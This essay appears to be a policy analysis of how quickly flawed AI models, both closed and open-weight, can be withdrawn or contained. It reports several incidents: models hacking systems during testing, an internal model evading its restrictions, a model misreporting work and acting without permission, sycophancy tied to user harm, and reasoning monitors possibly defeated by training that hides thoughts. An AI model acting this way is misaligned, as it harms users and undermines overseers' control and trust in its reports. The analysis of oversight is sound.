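Other companies had the same problem as OpenAI. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta both disclosed in the following weeks that their models had hacked real systems during testing before release. All of these incidents happened in the companies' own testing, not in customer use. A developer that counts only customer activity as usage will miss a good deal of what its models are doing.

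### A training error that users could not have noticed

Monitors that read a model's reasoning are useful only if the reasoning shows what the model is doing. During training, other AI models called graders score the model's attempts at each task. If the graders can see the reasoning, the model may learn to leave bad behaviour out of it without changing the behaviour, because mentioning it lowers the score. Developers therefore try to hide the reasoning from the graders.

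In 2026 OpenAI disclosed that it had accidentally shown graders the models' reasoning while training several models it later released, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. It found the mistake by building an automatic check and running it on past training runs. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, which assesses OpenAI's account, mentions that Anthropic had made a similar mistake. Graders saw the reasoning in 8% of the training episodes for Claude Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

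Usage data probably wouldn't have revealed this mistake, however much of it there was. If a model has learned to leave a thought out of its reasoning, the record of the conversation looks the same as if the thought had never occurred to it. Having the weights wouldn't have helped outsiders either, because the evidence was in records of how OpenAI had set up the training, which only OpenAI had. Even OpenAI didn't find the mistake until it built a tool to search for it.

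OpenAI concluded that the mistake had probably done little damage. Letting the graders see the reasoning did not measurably change the scores they gave. A standard measure of how easily a monitor can detect misbehaviour from a model's reasoning also stayed roughly the same during the affected training. OpenAI repeated the training for GPT-5.4 Instant, a faster model that was also affected, and found no difference on that measure, but it did not repeat the training for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

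This evidence removed about 80% of the concern that the mistake would otherwise have caused Redwood Research's reviewer. The rest is about effects too small for OpenAI's measurements to detect. The affected graders scored 1.5% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's attempts. Suppose the model mentioned wanting power for itself in one in a thousand of those attempts, and got a lower score as a result. With enough training, it might learn not to mention this, and neither of OpenAI's measures would change. The reviewer put the chance that the training had suppressed anything of this kind at perhaps 3%.

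An outsider can't narrow that down much further, because the answer depends partly on how much training the models received, which OpenAI treats as a commercial secret. OpenAI's staff told the reviewer that they thought the scenario was unlikely but couldn't share their reasons. Withdrawing the affected models might not remove the problem, because OpenAI sometimes trains new models on the output of older ones. Redwood Research warns that the new models could inherit any tendency to leave things out.

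## How quickly are closed models withdrawn once a flaw is known?

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a flawed version of GPT-4o from all ChatGPT users in about a day. It didn't permanently retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT until February 2026, by which time more than a dozen lawsuits blamed the chatbot for suicides and breakdowns. Switching the model off was quick both times, but OpenAI took much longer to decide to do it the second time.

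All four cases in this section come from OpenAI, which eventually acted in each one. If a company learns of a flaw and quietly leaves the model running, outsiders may never hear about it, so these cases probably make closed developers look quicker than they are.

### The flattering update of April 2025

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), staff watched early usage and user feedback over the next two days, and by Sunday it was clear that the model wasn't behaving as they wanted. Late that night they changed the system prompt, which reduced much of the harm straight away. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because they were trying to keep the service stable and avoid new problems.

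OpenAI took about three days to recognize the flaw, less than a day to decide on a rollback and about a day to finish it, or roughly five days in all.

OpenAI could have acted sooner, because it had some warning before the launch. A few expert testers had said that the model "felt" slightly off. But the standard tests looked good, and so did an A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new version and seemed to like it. OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for a while but didn't test for it before launches. It chose to trust the good results over the testers' misgivings, and later called that the wrong decision.

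The A/B test was a poor check for sycophancy because it measured whether users liked the model, and users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. The update had added a training reward based on a similar signal, users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy under control.

OpenAI contained the worst version of GPT-4o in five days, but the rollback left a milder form of the same flaw in use. A *Wall Street Journal* report republished by To Vima, a Greek newspaper, says that OpenAI went back to a March version that was still sycophantic.

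### GPT-4o's long retirement

OpenAI first tried to retire GPT-4o in August 2025, when it launched GPT-5. Willison (2025), in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*, reported that the older models disappeared from each person's ChatGPT account as soon as GPT-5 arrived there, with no notice period. The next day, after many complaints, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to bring GPT-4o back for paying users.

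| Date | What OpenAI did with GPT-4o |
|---|---|
| 7 August 2025 | Removed it from ChatGPT |
| 8 August 2025 | Promised to bring it back for paying users |
| 12 August 2025 | Had it back on the menu for all paying users |
| Late October 2025 | Said it would stay for paying adults, at least for now |
| 29 January 2026 | Announced its retirement from ChatGPT |
| 13 February 2026 | Removed it from ChatGPT, except for some business uses |
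| 3 April 2026 | Ended the business exception |
| 14 October 2026 | Announced the retirement of two versions still in the API |
| 14 January 2027 | Planned shutdown of those two versions |

The August removal wasn't purely a safety measure, since one aim of GPT-5, according to Willison, was to spare users a confusing menu of models. But OpenAI already knew about the flaw. Shortly before the launch, it had acknowledged that GPT-4o had in some cases failed to recognize signs of delusion or emotional dependency. To Vima reports that in October Altman said publicly that the model was harming some users, and promised in the same session to keep it.

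In early 2026 a California judge consolidated 13 lawsuits against OpenAI involving ChatGPT users who had killed themselves, attempted suicide or had mental breakdowns, and in at least one case killed somebody else. One suit alleges that GPT-4o coached a man towards suicide. The Human Line Project, a support group, had collected about 300 cases of delusions related to chatbots and said that most involved GPT-4o. These are allegations and self-reported cases, and GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model for most users until August 2025, so it would account for many such cases even if it were no worse than other models. However, researchers thought it was particularly prone to sycophancy.

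When OpenAI (2026) announced GPT-4o's final retirement, it said that newer models now had the warmth people had liked in GPT-4o and that only 0.1% of users still chose the older model each day. OpenAI didn't mention harm, but people briefed on the decision told the *Journal* that the company was retiring the model partly because it had found the potential for harm difficult to contain.

By most definitions of containment, GPT-4o's use in ChatGPT was contained before OpenAI removed it, mostly because OpenAI had made GPT-5 the default and limited GPT-4o to paying users. But the 0.1% of ChatGPT's users who still used it could be hundreds of thousands of people. They had to pay at least $20 a month and select GPT-4o from a submenu for every new chat, so they were probably among the people most attached to it, and perhaps most at risk from a model that was too quick to agree with them.

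Business customers could keep using GPT-4o in custom versions of ChatGPT until 3 April, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. Developers can still use two 2024 versions through the API, both of which predate the April 2025 update. OpenAI plans to shut them down in January 2027, more than 20 months after the rollback. VentureBeat reported that OpenAI would remove another version, chatgpt-4o-latest, from the API on 16 February 2026, after about three months' notice.

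### An internal model that came back

The long-running model that got around its restrictions to post results on GitHub had no paying customers, only a limited group of users at OpenAI. OpenAI paused their access after this and similar incidents. It hasn't said when staff noticed the problem, when they paused the model or when they restored it. On 20 July 2026, it said only that the model had been back in use for several weeks.

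OpenAI had found that its models got worse at remembering instructions during long tasks, so before restoring access it trained this one to remember them. It says this kept the model aligned for longer. The monitor OpenAI built can also pause a session and alert the user, who then decides whether the model should continue. OpenAI reported no serious circumvention of the safeguards since the restart.

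Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the AI newsletter thezvi, praised OpenAI for the pause but argued that it had brought back a model that was still severely misaligned. He thought the model was putting the task ahead of its instructions rather than simply forgetting to stay inside its restrictions, and that the new monitor mostly caught it doing so. The published evidence doesn't settle this, because OpenAI's replays measured what the safeguards caught, and it gave no figures for how often the model still tried to get around its restrictions. If Mowshowitz is right, the pause gave OpenAI better control over the flaw but didn't remove it.

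OpenAI was stricter with another internal model that summer. Fortune (2026) reports that the company has deactivated the unreleased model that played a key role in the Hugging Face intrusion.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026, *Wall Street Journal*) reported that researchers had raised concerns during internal testing. The model was better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks without help, but it was less honest about what it had and hadn't done, and more likely to go ahead without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when this might be unsafe.

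The second problem is partly a side effect of an improvement OpenAI wanted. Earlier models sometimes gave up too easily, and GPT-6.1 Astra did this less. *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* (Pearl, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between keeping a model within its task and avoiding "laziness" when the task gets difficult. Pearl concluded that the model was a faulty product and that OpenAI deserved credit for not shipping it.

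Because OpenAI cancelled the launch, the public was not exposed to this model's flaws. OpenAI hasn't said when its tests first showed the problem or how long it took to decide. The model's predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, came out on 3 September, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), and OpenAI announced the cancellation 25 days later.

OpenAI faced a similar decision in April 2025, when it released the GPT-4o update that it later rolled back. After the rollback, it promised to treat problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests looked good. It did so at least once, with GPT-6.1 Astra, which was otherwise an improvement.

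### Is deciding the slow part?

A plausible hypothesis is that switching off a closed model takes hours or days, but deciding to do so is slow and hard to predict. Only two of the four cases have enough dates to test this.

| Case | Time to know | Time to decide | Time to carry out |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | About 3 days | Less than a day | About a day |
| GPT-4o in ChatGPT, 2025–26 | Known by early August 2025 | Nearly 6 months | 15 days for most users |
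| Internal long-running model, 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | Nothing to withdraw |

GPT-4o's retirement fits the hypothesis well. OpenAI announced that it would retire the model 175 days after launching GPT-5, and removed it 15 days later, after what was mostly a notice period. It had removed GPT-4o without notice in August, so the delay wasn't technical. The April update fits less well, because OpenAI took longer to work out that there was a problem than to decide to withdraw the update, which it did within a day.

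The April decision was easier than the August one. In April the flawed version was a few days old, hardly anyone depended on it, and OpenAI could restore the previous version. By August GPT-4o was 15 months old and had many devoted users. Older models are likely to be harder to withdraw than new ones, which is unfortunate if a flaw takes months to find.

The hypothesis also needs changing for business customers. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available API model, three months for specialized versions and as little as two weeks for previews. Switching off a generally available model may still take only a day, but under this policy it happens at least six months after the decision. Customers may also be able to keep a model running after its official shutdown by paying for dedicated capacity.

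OpenAI can shorten the notice it gives before retiring a model when safety or legal compliance requires it. The two GPT-4o versions still in the API got three months' notice instead of six, but so did GPT-4.1 on the same day, so the reason probably wasn't GPT-4o's flattery. Closed developers have a clear advantage in withdrawing derivative models. Customers' fine-tuned versions shut down along with the model they came from, so OpenAI doesn't have to track them down one by one.

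### Why a company hesitates

The obvious reason to keep a flawed model available is money. People inside OpenAI credited GPT-4o with helping ChatGPT gain large numbers of daily users in 2024 and 2025, according to To Vima. When the model disappeared in August 2025, some customers cancelled their subscriptions (Ticong, 2025, *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations*). OpenAI then made it available only to paying customers, which gave the people most attached to the flawed model a reason to keep paying. Withdrawing a model that nobody outside the company has used can also slow the company's own work, as an OpenAI employee quoted by Mowshowitz said happened when the internal model was paused.

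Customers who build on a model have a different objection. Their software may depend on how one version behaves, and a replacement that is better overall can still break it. OpenAI advises customers to run the same requests through both models and compare the answers, speed and cost before switching. A hospital might reasonably want months for this. Long notice periods protect customers from sudden changes but keep a flawed version in use.

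The attachment of ordinary users is harder to weigh, because withdrawing the model may itself harm some of them. One man told the *Journal* that GPT-4o had talked him out of suicide. A former family therapist who uses it feared that losing it could lead to suicides. More than 20,000 people signed petitions, most of them presumably for less desperate reasons. After the August removal, Willison noted that ChatGPT should be more careful with people who rely on it for advice about their lives, but that taking that support away without warning could hurt them too. This is a good argument for giving notice and helping people move to another model, but not for keeping the old one indefinitely, since people's dependence on it is part of what was wrong with it.

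Some users tried to get around the retirement. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) described their efforts days before the model disappeared. They didn't have the weights, so they could only imitate GPT-4o or reach it through the API while OpenAI still offered it there. If GPT-4o had been open-weight, they could have kept it permanently.

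People may also disagree about whether the behaviour is a flaw. The lawsuits blame deaths on GPT-4o's habit of affirming whatever users said, but its admirers valued that habit. Similarly, a user tired of being asked for permission might have liked the behaviour that OpenAI's researchers counted against GPT-6.1 Astra. More data on how often the behaviour occurs won't settle these disagreements, because somebody has to decide how much of it is acceptable.

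### Deciding in advance

Settling most of a decision before anything goes wrong can make it faster. Joe O'Brien, Shaun Ee and Zoe Williams of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, proposed this in *Deployment Corrections* (2023). The paper borrows from the way companies respond to computer break-ins and describes four stages: preparing, monitoring, carrying out a correction, and recovering afterwards.

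They also described responses short of withdrawing a model, such as blocking particular users, limiting how often people can call the model, disabling a feature or forbidding certain uses. They advised developers to keep control over access to their models, set up teams for this work, and make sure in advance that customers accept that such corrections may happen. They were writing about catastrophic risks and excluded open-weight models because a developer has little means of enforcing the restrictions on them.

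OpenAI now does several of these things, though it may have taken them from ordinary security practice rather than the paper. It warns customers, through a safety exception to its notice periods, that a model could disappear early. The system prompt change in April 2025 was a partial correction that reached users before the full rollback did. OpenAI's 30-minute rule on serious alerts goes further by limiting how long staff may take to decide.

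OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes simple detectors that read the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to AI investigators, which examine the model's actions and reasoning. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system detecting something concerning. If it looks like a serious security breach, the safety, security and research teams get an urgent message and then have 30 minutes to decide. If everything works as planned, a decision that once took weeks should take about an hour.

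The rule makes pausing the default, so staff who want to continue have to show that nothing is wrong. The monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers. OpenAI had paused some training for two weeks after the Hugging Face intrusion, and on 18 August it was still holding back its largest planned training run of this kind.

But the rule wouldn't have helped with GPT-4o. It applies to likely security breaches, such as a model breaking out of its test environment, and it pauses a particular activity, not a model that millions of people use. OpenAI hasn't published a comparable deadline for deciding what to do about a model that flatters its users or misreports its work.

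### What a company has to disclose

Publicity can also speed up the decision to withdraw a model. Complaints about GPT-4o's update spread within days because anyone could see the flattery, but people outside OpenAI could not complain about the internal model until the company described it. Disclosure laws could in principle require companies to reveal such problems, but existing laws require very little of this.

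The two state laws, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, are mainly about catastrophes above the 50-casualty or $1 billion threshold. SB 53, as signed in September 2025, also requires developers to report if they lose control of a model and this kills or injures someone. They must also report if a model deceives them to get around their controls in a way that materially increases the risk of a catastrophe, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke such behaviour. California gives developers 15 days to report, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger, while New York gives them 72 hours.

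None of the four cases clearly meets these conditions. The GPT-4o lawsuits concern separate users in separate conversations, not one disaster or a model escaping control. GPT-6.1 Astra was never released. The internal model that disguised a login credential comes closest, but it would meet the conditions only if OpenAI had concluded that this behavior made a catastrophe materially more likely. The model had also told its user what it was doing.

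Critics say the bar for reporting is so high that "only the most grievous incidents will actually be reported", as Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a legal think tank, told Booth. Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act, said the version the legislature passed would have required OpenAI to disclose the Hugging Face intrusion. He blamed lobbying by OpenAI and others for the weaker version the governor signed.

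With a lower bar for reporting, regulators would have to read many more reports. An OpenAI employee told Booth that related incidents had been happening inside the company for a while and that models had broken out of their test environments before. If a law covered every such escape, regulators could miss the serious ones. But the remark also suggests that outsiders have heard about only a fraction of these incidents. A reasonable compromise might be to require a short notice to a regulator for every escape and a full report only for serious cases.

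For now, companies mostly choose what to disclose and when. OpenAI acknowledged its part in the Hugging Face intrusion the day after discovering the link. It apparently took longer to disclose that its agents had breached an Australian health statistics site, one of several incidents listed in *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* (Kobie, 2026). Australia's prime minister complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" to reveal the breach.

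## What can be contained once the weights are public?

OpenAI could switch off GPT-4o as soon as it decided to, but the developer of an open-weight model can't switch off copies that others have downloaded. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio and colleagues write that once anyone can download the weights, a "wholesale rollback" of the copies is impossible and there is no guarantee that users will adopt a fix.

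Containment depends on how much of the model's use a developer, a hosting provider or a regulator can still affect. It doesn't require every copy to disappear, because an unused copy on a disk adds nothing to exposure.

Casper and colleagues put downloads of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b at more than three million a month from Hugging Face alone. That figure doesn't measure how many copies are running or how many people use them, because a company's servers may download the same file every time they start up, and a single copy may serve thousands of people. OpenAI would not know whom to tell if it found a serious flaw in the model.

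### Three attempted withdrawals

Companies have occasionally tried to take back an open-weight model, or part of one.

| Model | What the company removed | When | Reason | What happened to the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WizardLM-2 (Microsoft) | The whole release | April 2024, within hours of release | A missed safety test | Other people uploaded them again |
| VibeVoice (Microsoft) | The code and the largest version | By 5 September 2025, 11 days after release | Misuse | Copies were still online in August 2026 |
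| Gemma 3 (Google) | Access through one Google website | 31 October 2025 | Invented accusations | Google left them available |

Microsoft researchers published the language model WizardLM-2 on 15 April 2024 and deleted it the same day. In a statement reproduced by Android Authority, they said they had forgotten the "toxicity testing" that Microsoft required before a release. Several people had downloaded the model before the deletion, and they put it back on GitHub and Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test*.

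The hosting provider OctoAI also hosted WizardLM-2, and kept it available after Microsoft withdrew it. The withdrawal made people more curious, and Reddit users clamoured for a model they presumed was toxic. OctoAI then had Vijil, a company that evaluates AI models, run the missing toxicity test. WizardLM-2 scored 98.33, compared with 89.46 for the Mistral model it was built on, where a higher score means less toxic. This is one commercial test, published by a company selling access to the model, but it suggests that the withdrawal wouldn't have prevented much harm.

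OctoAI offered the model under the name "mixtral-8x22b-finetuned", so anyone searching for hosts that still served WizardLM-2 could easily have missed it.

VibeVoice turns text into speech, in recordings of up to 90 minutes with up to four speakers. Microsoft released it on 25 August 2025 (*VibeVoice*, 2025). It later removed the code in response to misuse rather than misalignment. According to a notice dated 5 September, Microsoft had found that people used the tool in ways inconsistent with its stated intent.

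Somebody had uploaded a copy of the largest version on 4 September, according to *vibevoice-models*, a Hugging Face page that preserves it, and volunteers republished the missing code. By August 2026 Hugging Face also carried *VibeVoice-7B-hf*, a version adapted to work with Hugging Face's own software. Microsoft's withdrawal was only partial. In July 2026 its *VibeVoice* collection on Hugging Face still included a smaller version, listed with about 35,000 downloads. According to the same page that preserves the largest version, Microsoft's audible disclaimer and hidden watermark are part of the weights and survive in the copies. Precautions built into the weights can therefore spread along with any flaws, at least until somebody trains the precautions out.

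Gemma comes closest to a case of misalignment. US Senator Marsha Blackburn published a letter complaining that the model had invented accusations of sexual misconduct against her. Within hours, Google announced that it was removing Gemma from AI Studio, its website for trying out models, as Whitwam (2025) reported in *Google removes Gemma models from AI Studio after GOP senator’s complaint*. The company said AI Studio was for developers and that other people had been using Gemma there to ask factual questions. It kept the model available through its API, according to VentureBeat.

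Google said the accusations were hallucinations and that all large language models produce them. They count as misalignment in the broad sense because neither Google nor its users wanted them, but getting facts wrong is a different problem from ignoring instructions.

Three weeks later Blackburn wrote to Google again. In *Blackburn Holds Google's Feet to the Fire After Company Dodges Accountability* (2025), her office quotes her as saying that developers had already built the same weights into hundreds of applications and that the model "has not been contained". She was right, but she also told Google to shut its models down completely until it could control them. Google could do that only for the copies on its own servers. Users on Google's developer forum later reported, in *Gemma 3 API not working*, that the hosted Gemma 3 models had stopped working overnight, while Gemma 4 still worked.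 They didn't know why, and Google may simply have been retiring an old model.

None of these cases shows what would happen if a developer tried to recall a model because it was badly misaligned. Some people wanted WizardLM-2 because Microsoft had withdrawn it. Fewer volunteers would probably work to preserve a model that deletes its users' files.

### How much of the use is on other companies' servers?

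Tse and colleagues point out that after release, the companies that distribute and run the model have the main remaining control over it. A hosting provider can replace a flawed model for all its customers at once, much as the developer of a closed model can. How much this helps depends on what share of use is hosted, and there doesn't seem to be a published figure for that.

Hosting probably matters most for large models, because they are expensive to run privately. Solaiman and colleagues estimate that running DeepSeek's V3 takes at least $256,000 worth of processors, while a million tokens of its output cost $1.10 through an API. Few people who need the model only occasionally would buy the hardware, though some companies rent it and run the model themselves. Small models that run on a laptop are more likely to be on private machines, beyond any host's control.

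Contacting the hosts would be fairly easy. *The Silent Hyperparameter* (2026) counts 200 systems for running models, including 51 managed platforms and 28 routers, which pass customers' requests on to other hosts. A developer could write to all 79 in a day. The other 121 are programs that people install on hardware they control. Adding a warning to those programs wouldn't reach everybody, since 43 of them had gone six months without an update.

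Getting the hosts to act could be harder. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026), a study of hosted DeepSeek and Qwen models, found that the most heavily used models tended to have many providers. Containing a flaw in a popular model would therefore usually require many companies to act, and any that don't can gain customers from those that do.

The worked example with invented numbers gives a sense of how much hosts could achieve. There, the open-weight model had 30 days of full use before a fix was ready, and the slow switch to the corrected version added another 110 over the rest of the year. Suppose that hosts carry a share h of the use and all of them switch within seven days, while everybody else switches as slowly as before. Exposure over the year is then

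E = 30 + 7h + 110(1 − h).

If half of all use is hosted, exposure falls from 140 days to about 89. Matching the closed model's 72 days would require hosts to handle about two thirds of use. If hosts with a fifth of the hosted traffic refused to switch to the corrected version, the required share would rise to a little over four fifths. The formula also assumes that customers accept that version instead of moving to another host or downloading a copy.

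### Users who move on anyway

Hosted customers also change models for reasons unrelated to flaws. *The ATOM Report* (2026) tracks open models on OpenRouter, one of the routers. Meta's models accounted for 37.4% of the tokens in January 2025 and none by August, as customers moved to Chinese models. If the fall was steady, that is equivalent to roughly 100 days at their peak share, somewhat more than the closed model's 72 days of exposure, but nobody was trying to withdraw Meta's models.

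People running their own copies seem slower to abandon a model. In the study that tracked internet-reachable Ollama installations for nearly a year, Llama 3, another Meta model, appeared on almost every day. The two studies measure different things, since one busy OpenRouter customer may generate more text than hundreds of forgotten installations. Together, they suggest that hosted use can disappear within months while a small remainder stays on private machines for much longer.

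Even hosted use doesn't always fall quickly. DeepSeek's V3 and R1 had up to 75.6% of the tokens in June 2025 and still 31.1% in January 2026, four months after the *Washington Post* reported R1's insecure code. These figures don't separate R1 from V3, and because traffic was growing, a smaller share may not mean less use.

### Removing the download page, or replacing what is on it

Hugging Face and GitHub can take down a model's page. Bengio and colleagues consider this a significant barrier to many casual malicious users, but not to determined ones, who can find a copy elsewhere. Takedowns should work better against misalignment than against misuse, because a firm looking for a customer service model has no reason to search for a withdrawn one. But they only stop new downloads, and a popular model may have been downloaded for months before anyone finds a flaw.

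Replacing the files can also reach some existing users. Many programs store only a model's name and use a function called from_pretrained() to fetch the weights from Hugging Face. If the developer puts corrected weights under the same name, a program that doesn't ask for a particular version will get them the next time it checks for updates. This is the closest an open-weight developer can come to a remote fix. It doesn't work for programs that run from a stored copy or specify an exact version. Careful engineers often set programs up this way so that their software won't change unexpectedly, which means a hospital that follows good practice could be among the last to get the fix.

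Developers more often publish a new version separately and leave users to find it, which could be difficult. *Towards Semantic Versioning of Open Pre-trained Language Model Releases on Hugging Face* (2024) found that 57% of major versions and 65% of minor ones were missing from the model owner's pages. The weight files had changed between minor versions in only 48% of cases, so users couldn't tell from a new version number whether the model itself was different.

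The best evidence on how often software projects change models comes from *When AI Models Become Dependencies* (Banyongrakkul, Zahedi and colleagues, 2026), which compared successive releases of 323 open-source projects that use open models. Projects added, removed or replaced a model in 406 of 2,814 new releases, or about one in seven. Changes to ordinary software libraries were three times as common.

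Many of those changes wouldn't have removed a flawed model. Projects tended to collect models instead of replacing them, and some developers added a second model just to check the first. A project could therefore adopt the corrected version and still keep the flawed one running.

These were routine releases, and developers who knew about a serious flaw would presumably act faster. Still, the Qualys figures on security patches give little reason to expect a quick switch, even when the danger is well known. Replacing a model can take more work than installing a patch, because the new model's answers may affect everything built around the old one.

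### Do warnings reach the people who need them?

Hugging Face shows security warnings on models that outside scanners have flagged, so researchers can check whether people keep using them. In *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) searched public code on GitHub for the names of 16,977 flagged models and found 3,757 of them (22.1%) in more than 5,000 projects. The flagged models also appeared in 185 software packages and more than 1,200 applications on Hugging Face, and had at least 419 fine-tuned descendants.

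One of them, a small model that classifies text as positive or negative, had about 655,000 downloads. Its name appeared in 449 projects, five of which distributed ready-to-run packages that included the model. Taking down the model's page would not remove it from those packages.

The 22.1% figure doesn't measure the share of users who ignore warnings. Many of the other models may never have had any users, and some developers may have added a model before the scanners flagged it. Most of the code could belong to abandoned projects. But Nguyen and colleagues found no sign in the code they analysed closely that developers checked where a model came from, and some developers had turned off the available protections.

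The flags concern security problems, such as files that can run hidden code when a program opens them. A warning that a model deletes people's work might get more attention, but it would have to reach the same developers by the same routes unless the original download was gated. In that case, the model's developer has a list of people to contact, but the list doesn't include anyone who got a copy from somebody else.

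### Tracing derivative models

Warnings about a flawed model should also go to anyone using its derivatives. The simplest way to find derivatives is to use the Hugging Face labels that name the model each one came from, as Nguyen and colleagues did to count descendants. But uploaders don't always fill in these labels.

Tse and colleagues describe several tools for finding the rest. One infers a model's ancestry from its weights, and another hides a watermark in the weights that is meant to survive later changes. Researchers have also proposed a searchable map of public models and how they are related. People can defeat the first two tools with some effort, which is a serious weakness for catching criminals. It matters less for misalignment, because a company that fine-tuned Llama to answer customers' questions has no reason to hide that it did so.

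These tools also can't find a derivative that a company keeps on its own servers. Even when they show that a model is a derivative, somebody still has to test it for the flaw, because further training may have removed the flaw or made it worse.

A flaw can also spread without the weights. CrowdStrike found many of R1's political biases in a smaller model that DeepSeek had made by training Llama on R1's answers. A tool that compares weights would correctly trace that model to Llama, so it could miss the connection with R1.

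### Repairing a flaw without the developer

Defenders of open weights answer some of these concerns well by pointing out that a user who has the weights doesn't need to wait for the developer. Tse and colleagues cite the argument that open release gets bias and security flaws patched sooner, but add that this depends on people having the skills and coordination to act.

A company that read about gpt-oss-20b deleting important files to reach a target could remove percentage targets from its instructions in minutes. For a flaw that is harder to fix, it could check the model's actions with a separate program or fine-tune the model on examples of better behaviour.

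Having the weights helps most when the developer is slow, unwilling to act or out of business. OpenAI rolled back GPT-4o's flattering update in April 2025, but took about nine more months to announce the model's final retirement from ChatGPT. If GPT-4o had been open-weight, a clinic using it could have retrained its own copy in the first week. However, customers of a closed model can also change its instructions or switch to another model, so the weights are most useful to people who need to keep a particular model, perhaps because they have already adapted it to their work.

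A user's private fix changes only that user's copy of the model, so a company that accounts for 1% of the model's use removes only 1% of future exposure. A large hosting provider could remove far more, without the developer's approval. For total exposure to fall quickly, either a few large hosts would have to make the repair, or someone would have to publish it and persuade many others to adopt it, which again faces the problem of slow uptake.

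Users also can't fix a flaw they don't know about, such as R1's insecure code before it was reported. Fine-tuning to fix one flaw can accidentally weaken a model's safety training. A company that fine-tunes its model to stop flattering users should therefore retest it for other flaws, which small companies may not be able to do.

### What could a European recall order do?

On paper, the European Union's AI Act provides a way to recall open-weight models. Under Article 93, the European Commission can ask the provider of a general-purpose AI model to restrict, withdraw or recall it. The provider is, roughly, whoever develops the model and puts it on the EU market. A provider that doesn't comply risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

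The provider of a closed model can obey the Commission by switching the model off in the EU. The provider of an open-weight model can take down its own download page, close any hosted service it runs, publish a warning, and ask Hugging Face and other hosts to do the same. It can't disable a copy on a hospital's server. The Commission can't use Article 93 to make the hospital stop using the model, because the hospital isn't the model's provider.

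The Act defines a recall by its aim, which is to get an AI system returned, taken out of service or disabled. This suggests that a provider who made every reasonable effort might have complied even if most copies stayed in use. But the definition was written for AI systems, meaning finished products, and it isn't clear how it applies to models.

A company that modifies a model becomes a provider itself if the changes significantly alter the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, as Tse and colleagues explain. The Commission could then send that company its own order. Ordinary fine-tuning will often change too little for this. The original developer is then the only provider for a derivative that still has the flaw, and may not know the derivative exists.

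National authorities have a separate power over AI systems that present a risk. They can order a company to correct, withdraw or recall a product, including one built on a copy of an open-weight model. This could remove a flawed model from a medical product sold across Europe, but the authority has to know which model the product uses and has to act product by product.

The EU's voluntary code for developers of general-purpose models seems to accept these limits. According to Özcan and colleagues, it recognizes that open-weight models are hard to monitor after release, so it encourages developers to focus on adding safeguards before release, writing clear documentation and telling downstream users about the risks.

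A formal recall would still be useful as a warning. A compliance officer who never reads AI research would probably notice an order from the Commission, and hosting providers with European customers would have a strong reason to drop the model even if the order didn't bind them. The order would have much less effect on a developer with no business in Europe, or on someone running a copy at home.

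## Do closed models reveal flaws before open models catch up?

Because released weights are so hard to recall, it would help to learn about a flaw before anyone publishes a model that has it. Some researchers expect this to happen because the most capable models are closed. Dangerous behaviour that comes with greater capability should therefore appear first in a model that its developer can switch off. Everyone else would then have time to prepare before open-weight models catch up.

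### Two versions of the argument

In his version of the argument, published on Astral Codex Ten in August 2026, Scott Alexander supposes that the large companies have aligned their models but open-weight models are dangerous. With a lead of about six months, the aligned models could warn people and help plan a response, and he expects defenders to keep an advantage afterwards. The argument depends on the companies having solved alignment, and Alexander thinks nobody currently knows how to align AI.

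The early 2025 essay *We Have No Plan for Preventing Loss of Control in Open Models* recounts conversations at the Constellation Research Center in August 2024. Many safety researchers there worried less about open models than about models inside the leading companies. They most often said that any loss of control would appear first inside one of those companies, and that developers would then stop releasing equally capable open models or governments would make them stop.

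The essay disputes this. A company that found such a problem might keep quiet, and researchers have not agreed on what would count as serious evidence. Even after a clear warning, other companies might go on publishing weights, and no government had committed to stopping them.

Alexander also points out that an AI that wanted to take over would try not to alarm anyone until it was ready, so a closed model with that aim might give no warning. For less extreme flaws, the argument depends first on how far ahead the closed models are.

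### How long is the lead?

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 3 December 2026) gives the latest estimate. It takes an open-weight model's score on an index of many tests and finds the first publicly available closed model that scored at least as high. By this measure, the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. But it was only 64 days behind when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November. The 64 days matter for a warning, because anyone could already download the model during the other 29.

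Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind closed models at release, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind. Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open-weight model, was 175 days behind when it came out on 1 December.

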